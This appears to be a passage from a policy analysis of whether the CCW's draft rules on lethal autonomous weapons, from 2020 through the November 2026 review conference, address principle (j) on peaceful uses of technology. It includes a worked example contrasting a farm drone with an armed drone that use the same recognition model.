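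Brazil took up principle (j) in a working paper reprinted in FUNAG's conference record, *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2020). The paper sets out four paths towards a new protocol and lists the principles each would address. Principle (j) appears under two. One would bring governments, companies, scientists and military experts together to discuss legal standards for AI development, including codes of conduct and certification. The other would link foreign ministries with science ministries to exchange policies and help prevent unlawful proliferation.

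Brazil's approach differs from both the American and the Roadmap proposals in treating the principle as a reason to involve civilian experts in preparing rules. Brazil did not define "peaceful" or claim a right. This is consistent with its 2017 position.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots focused its commentary on human control and the contents of a treaty, and did not mention the principle.

Kārkliņš then compared the states' contributions in a paper on their "commonalities" (CCW/GGE.1/2020/WP.1). According to Bruun, he identified six recurring areas of agreement:

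- humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons;
- the principles apply throughout a weapon's life cycle;
- states need to do more work on human involvement;
- they need national measures to ensure lawful use;
- legal reviews should pay attention to the special features of the technology;
- the CCW remains the appropriate framework.

None of the six concerns peaceful uses, which suggests that the subject was not prominent in the contributions but does not show which governments left it out. Timing may also have mattered. UNODA dates the chair's paper 1 September 2020, the same day as the American commentary, although Reaching Critical Will dates it two weeks later.

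Another possible explanation is the way Kārkliņš put his question. He asked how states were applying the principles at national level, but (j) concerns what happens in the CCW. A defence ministry can describe its weapons reviews or its chain of command, but it has little to report about how it avoids hampering civilian technology through talks in Geneva. It was therefore unclear what the Russian Federation's 2025 statement that its legislation "fully provides for" the guiding principles could mean for (j).

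Bruun reports that when the Group met in September 2020, delegations could agree on a related idea, which was to limit the application of autonomous weapon systems rather than the technology itself, and to concentrate on preventing misuse. Russia, one of the states most concerned about restrictions on research, did not attend that meeting and so was not part of the agreement.

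## Whether draft rules on autonomous weapons would affect peaceful uses

The rules that the Group has drafted since 2024 would restrict weapons and how armed forces use them, but would not directly restrict civilian research, software or components. The draft of December 2025 has no clause on peaceful uses and hardly needs one, because its definition excludes civilian technology. A government's export controls, which principle (j) does not cover, are more likely than the draft rules to deprive a hospital or company of autonomous technology.

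### Proposals with and without a peaceful-use clause

Several governments wrote the idea into their proposals. Anand and Puscas treat the peaceful uses of AI as one of eleven themes in their comparison of drafts from 2021 and 2022. Besides the Roadmap, with its right of equal access, three of the drafts have a clause on the subject: Protocol VI, the "Outline" that France and Germany submitted in September 2021, and a later working paper by Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. France had wanted to delete the reference to peaceful uses in 2017, so it had at least stopped objecting by the time it submitted the Outline.

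The clause matters most in Protocol VI, whose eight sponsors wanted a binding treaty covering "all emerging technologies in the area of autonomous weapons systems". That phrase could cover sensors or software that nobody has yet built into a weapon. The sponsors also wanted governments to report every year on their compliance and to deal with violations by people under their jurisdiction. A cautious government might have responded with laws that affected civilian suppliers, who could then have appealed to the clause.

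*Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022), a paper by the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea, reproduced all eleven guiding principles, including (j), but added nothing on peaceful uses. It also proposed that states, where feasible, bring other disciplines into research and development, including through independent ethics reviews. These practices were voluntary and concerned weapons, so a university robotics laboratory would have had no reason to follow them.

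The more useful protection for companies in that paper is a proviso that states should bear in mind commercial restrictions on proprietary information when they share their experience of legal reviews or testing. The Group's draft of December 2025 retains a similar proviso but not principle (j).

The *Working paper* (2022) of the Non-Aligned Movement, the largest bloc of developing countries, called for a binding instrument. It also wanted the Group's mandate to take account of "the technology gap amongst States", which it listed together with the risk of an arms race. It did not mention peaceful uses or adopt the demand for equal access, which was the position of the Roadmap's ten sponsors.

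### What the rolling text covers

In 2024 the Group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, suggested that delegations work from a single draft, which he then revised between sessions. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains wording on which the Group had provisionally reached consensus. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" in which at least one weapon works together with other technological components. The combined system must be able to identify, select and engage a target with no human operator intervening in those tasks.

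This definition protects civilian technology by requiring both a weapon and other components that work together with it as one system. A camera, a navigation program or an image-recognition model does not meet the definition by itself, even if it would be useful to an army. The draft does not define "weapon", but the ordinary meaning of the word excludes most civilian machines.

Most of the rules concern the use of autonomous weapons. States may not use a weapon whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires, or direct one at civilians. They should limit the types of targets, the duration and the area of an operation, and make sure they can deactivate the weapon in time.

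The draft's only rule on production and trade is that states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that are incapable of lawful use. States may still keep or transfer the minimum number of these weapons necessary for training and for developing countermeasures. They could also go on making and selling other autonomous weapons, so the rule seems unlikely to stop anyone from selling a civilian product such as a delivery robot.

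The word "research" does not appear in the draft. States must take the rules into account when they design and develop autonomous weapons, and should carry out legal reviews while they study or develop them. These duties apply before the weapons are used, but only to weapons programmes.

The draft also does not name the guiding principles, although it repeats the substance of several, such as human responsibility and legal review. A peaceful-use clause would add little to the present definition. It could matter more if states later widened the definition, which the draft expressly allows.

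### An example: one model in a farm drone and a weapon

Suppose a company trains a model to recognise plants, animals and vehicles in aerial images. One customer installs it in a farm drone that finds and sprays weeds. Another installs it in an armed drone that finds and attacks military vehicles. Both drones identify, select and act on their targets without human help, but the rolling text excludes the farm drone because a crop sprayer is not a weapon.

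| Activity | Would the December 2025 text apply? |
|---|---|
| Research on the model, or its sale to a maker of farm equipment | No, because there is no weapon |
| Use of the farm drone | No, for the same reason |
| Sale of the model alone to a foreign arms manufacturer | No, because the model is only a component |
| Use of an armed drone that waits for an operator to approve each attack | Probably not, because the operator intervenes in the engagement |
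| Use of an armed drone that finds, chooses and attacks vehicles by itself | Yes, including the limits on targets, area and duration |
| Manufacture or transfer of that armed drone | Only if the weapon is incapable of lawful use |

The rules could still affect the company indirectly. Under them, a state should test the armed drone before deploying it, including in realistic simulations, and reduce unintended bias, including in data sets. The state's defence ministry would probably ask the company about the training data and how often the model fails. A company that sells only to farmers would not have to provide this information. Real-time learning also should not significantly change the armed drone's mission parameters without human intervention, but the farm drone could keep learning in flight without this limit.

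The definition leaves a gap in arms control. The company could train a version of the model specifically to find tanks and sell it abroad, and the rule on transfers would not apply, because software without a weapon is not an autonomous weapon system. A rule that closed this gap would have to cover software or components. Excluding civilian products from the rule would then be much harder, and the worry behind principle (j) would become serious.

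### How the text changed before its adoption

The Group adopted its final report, with the agreed elements of a future instrument, on 4 September 2026. The main late changes made the text less demanding for developers. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July 2026 draft report required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. These requirements would have been among the hardest for a supplier of machine-learning software to meet, since developers often cannot explain why a large model classified an image as it did.

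In a discussion in early 2026, some participants wanted earlier language requiring predictability, traceability and reliability put back into the text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The July draft included it, but the Group removed it again in the last week of talks.

The clearest account of the reaction is the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week. Brazil, Cuba, Ireland and Norway regretted the loss of this language. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. None of these five states attributed the cuts to concern for civilian technology. No delegation complained that the Group had left out peaceful uses. Even Cuba, which had asked about them in 2017, listed only other omissions.

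The final definition also seems narrower than the December one. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), reports that the final definition excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and the timing. Neither the article's account of the elements nor In den Bosch's summary at the preparatory meeting includes a peaceful-use clause.

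The ICRC wanted stricter rules and proposed a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". A combine harvester that stops when it detects a person relies on similar sensing, but the ban would not affect it, because the ban too would apply only to weapons. States could therefore go well beyond the agreed elements without restricting civilian machines, as long as they kept the same definition.

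The elements are not binding for now. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that they create no new legal obligations and do not change states' existing rights and duties.

### Export controls and access

Export controls work differently from the draft CCW rules. They require companies to obtain a licence before shipping a listed item, such as a chip, a sensor or a piece of software. Officials usually decide before anyone can be sure how the buyer will use it. Refusing a licence for an advanced AI chip affects a laboratory that wants to analyse medical scans as much as an army that wants to process drone footage.

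Principle (j) does not help such a laboratory, because a government that refuses a licence normally acts under its own law. The rolling text would not change this, since it neither requires governments to license chips or models nor prevents them from doing so.

A CCW rule would most plausibly reduce access to peaceful uses through the national laws that implement it. The rolling text would require states to take "all appropriate steps" to prevent and suppress violations of international law involving autonomous weapons by people or on territory under their jurisdiction. A government might cite this duty when it restricts the sale of targeting software, and a broadly worded law could then affect similar civilian software. The national law would be mostly at fault, since the duty covers only violations involving the weapons, but the government could present its restriction as carrying out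 an international commitment.

A clause stating that the instrument does not justify restrictions on civilian transfers would make it harder to defend such restrictions by citing the instrument, but it would not oblige anyone to export. The clause would therefore solve only a small part of the problem for countries that fear exclusion from AI technology.

At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, Maat for Peace, a non-governmental organisation, went further and asked for technology to be transferred to developing countries to prevent a monopoly. The agreed elements, as In den Bosch summarised them, include no such provision.

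### How states invoked peaceful uses from 2024 to 2026

Governments continued to raise the subject, though less often than one might expect from the wording of principle (j). The UN Secretary-General's 2024 report on autonomous weapons, A/79/88, collected their views, including the Russian and Japanese warnings about civilian research and innovation.

India made the clearest statement, at the September 2026 preparatory meeting that the United Nations transcribed. It wanted any future framework to leave room for "legitimate research" and for states to develop emerging technologies and use them peacefully. This is close to principle (j), although "legitimate research" could include military research. India also said that states should avoid stigmatizing these technologies, a point that resembles the American commentary of 2020.

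India then cited these concerns and the rapid pace of technological change to argue for a mandate that would give the Group "sufficient time" to continue deliberating. At that meeting, Austria, Brazil and others wanted to start negotiations. India did not identify any element of the agreed text that would impede civilian work. The word "Discussions" in principle (j) lets states invoke the principle in this way, without pointing to a specific provision. India's caution may still be reasonable for a future text, since negotiators could widen the definition, but it is a weak objection to the elements as they stood.

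Other opponents of new binding rules relied on arguments about military technology, which do not depend on any effect on farms or hospitals. Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and that autonomous weapons had big humanitarian advantages. The United States argued in a working paper of 4 November 2026 that a non-binding document would be easier to update as technology and military practice changed, according to 日本時事新聞. It also argued that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians.

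The Roadmap's sponsors seem to have put less emphasis on equal access. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) thanked the chair for his latest revision on behalf of 39 parties, including seven of the ten sponsors. Thanking him does not show that they had given up the demand for equal access. But at the preparatory meeting a year later, two of the sponsors, Panama and the Philippines, called for negotiations without mentioning access to AI, even though Panama listed what it considered the text's important gaps. Both had also spoken the day before, so they may have raised the point then.

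The UN General Assembly has also taken up autonomous weapons, including in resolution 80/57 of December 2025. Principle (j) does not cover such resolutions, but it would apply to any CCW measure that followed from them. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a new draft urging the CCW parties to move to negotiations, by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. India's worry about peaceful uses had evidently not persuaded most governments to put off negotiations.

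### The decision of November 2026

The parties decided the next step at a review conference in Geneva that closed on 20 November 2026. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed negotiations with fifteen meeting days a year and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft protocol a year earlier. The United States proposed a five-year mandate for a non-binding document.

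The conference kept Schialer's deadline but dropped the commitment to a protocol. It formally endorsed the elements and gave the Group two years, with ten meeting days a year, to draw up an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The instrument is to specify the principles and requirements of humanitarian law that apply to autonomous weapons, and how states should carry them out. The Group, which must report in 2028, will also consider whether the law needs further development and recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol.

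日本時事新聞 mentions neither the guiding principles nor peaceful uses in its account of the decision. The tasks it lists all concern humanitarian law and the form of the instrument. The parties also failed to agree on the preamble to their final declaration, which would have been a natural place to recall the 2019 principles.

A delegation can still propose a peaceful-use clause when the Group meets on 1 March 2027. The Group must again work by consensus, so any one state could block the clause or refuse to agree to a text without it.
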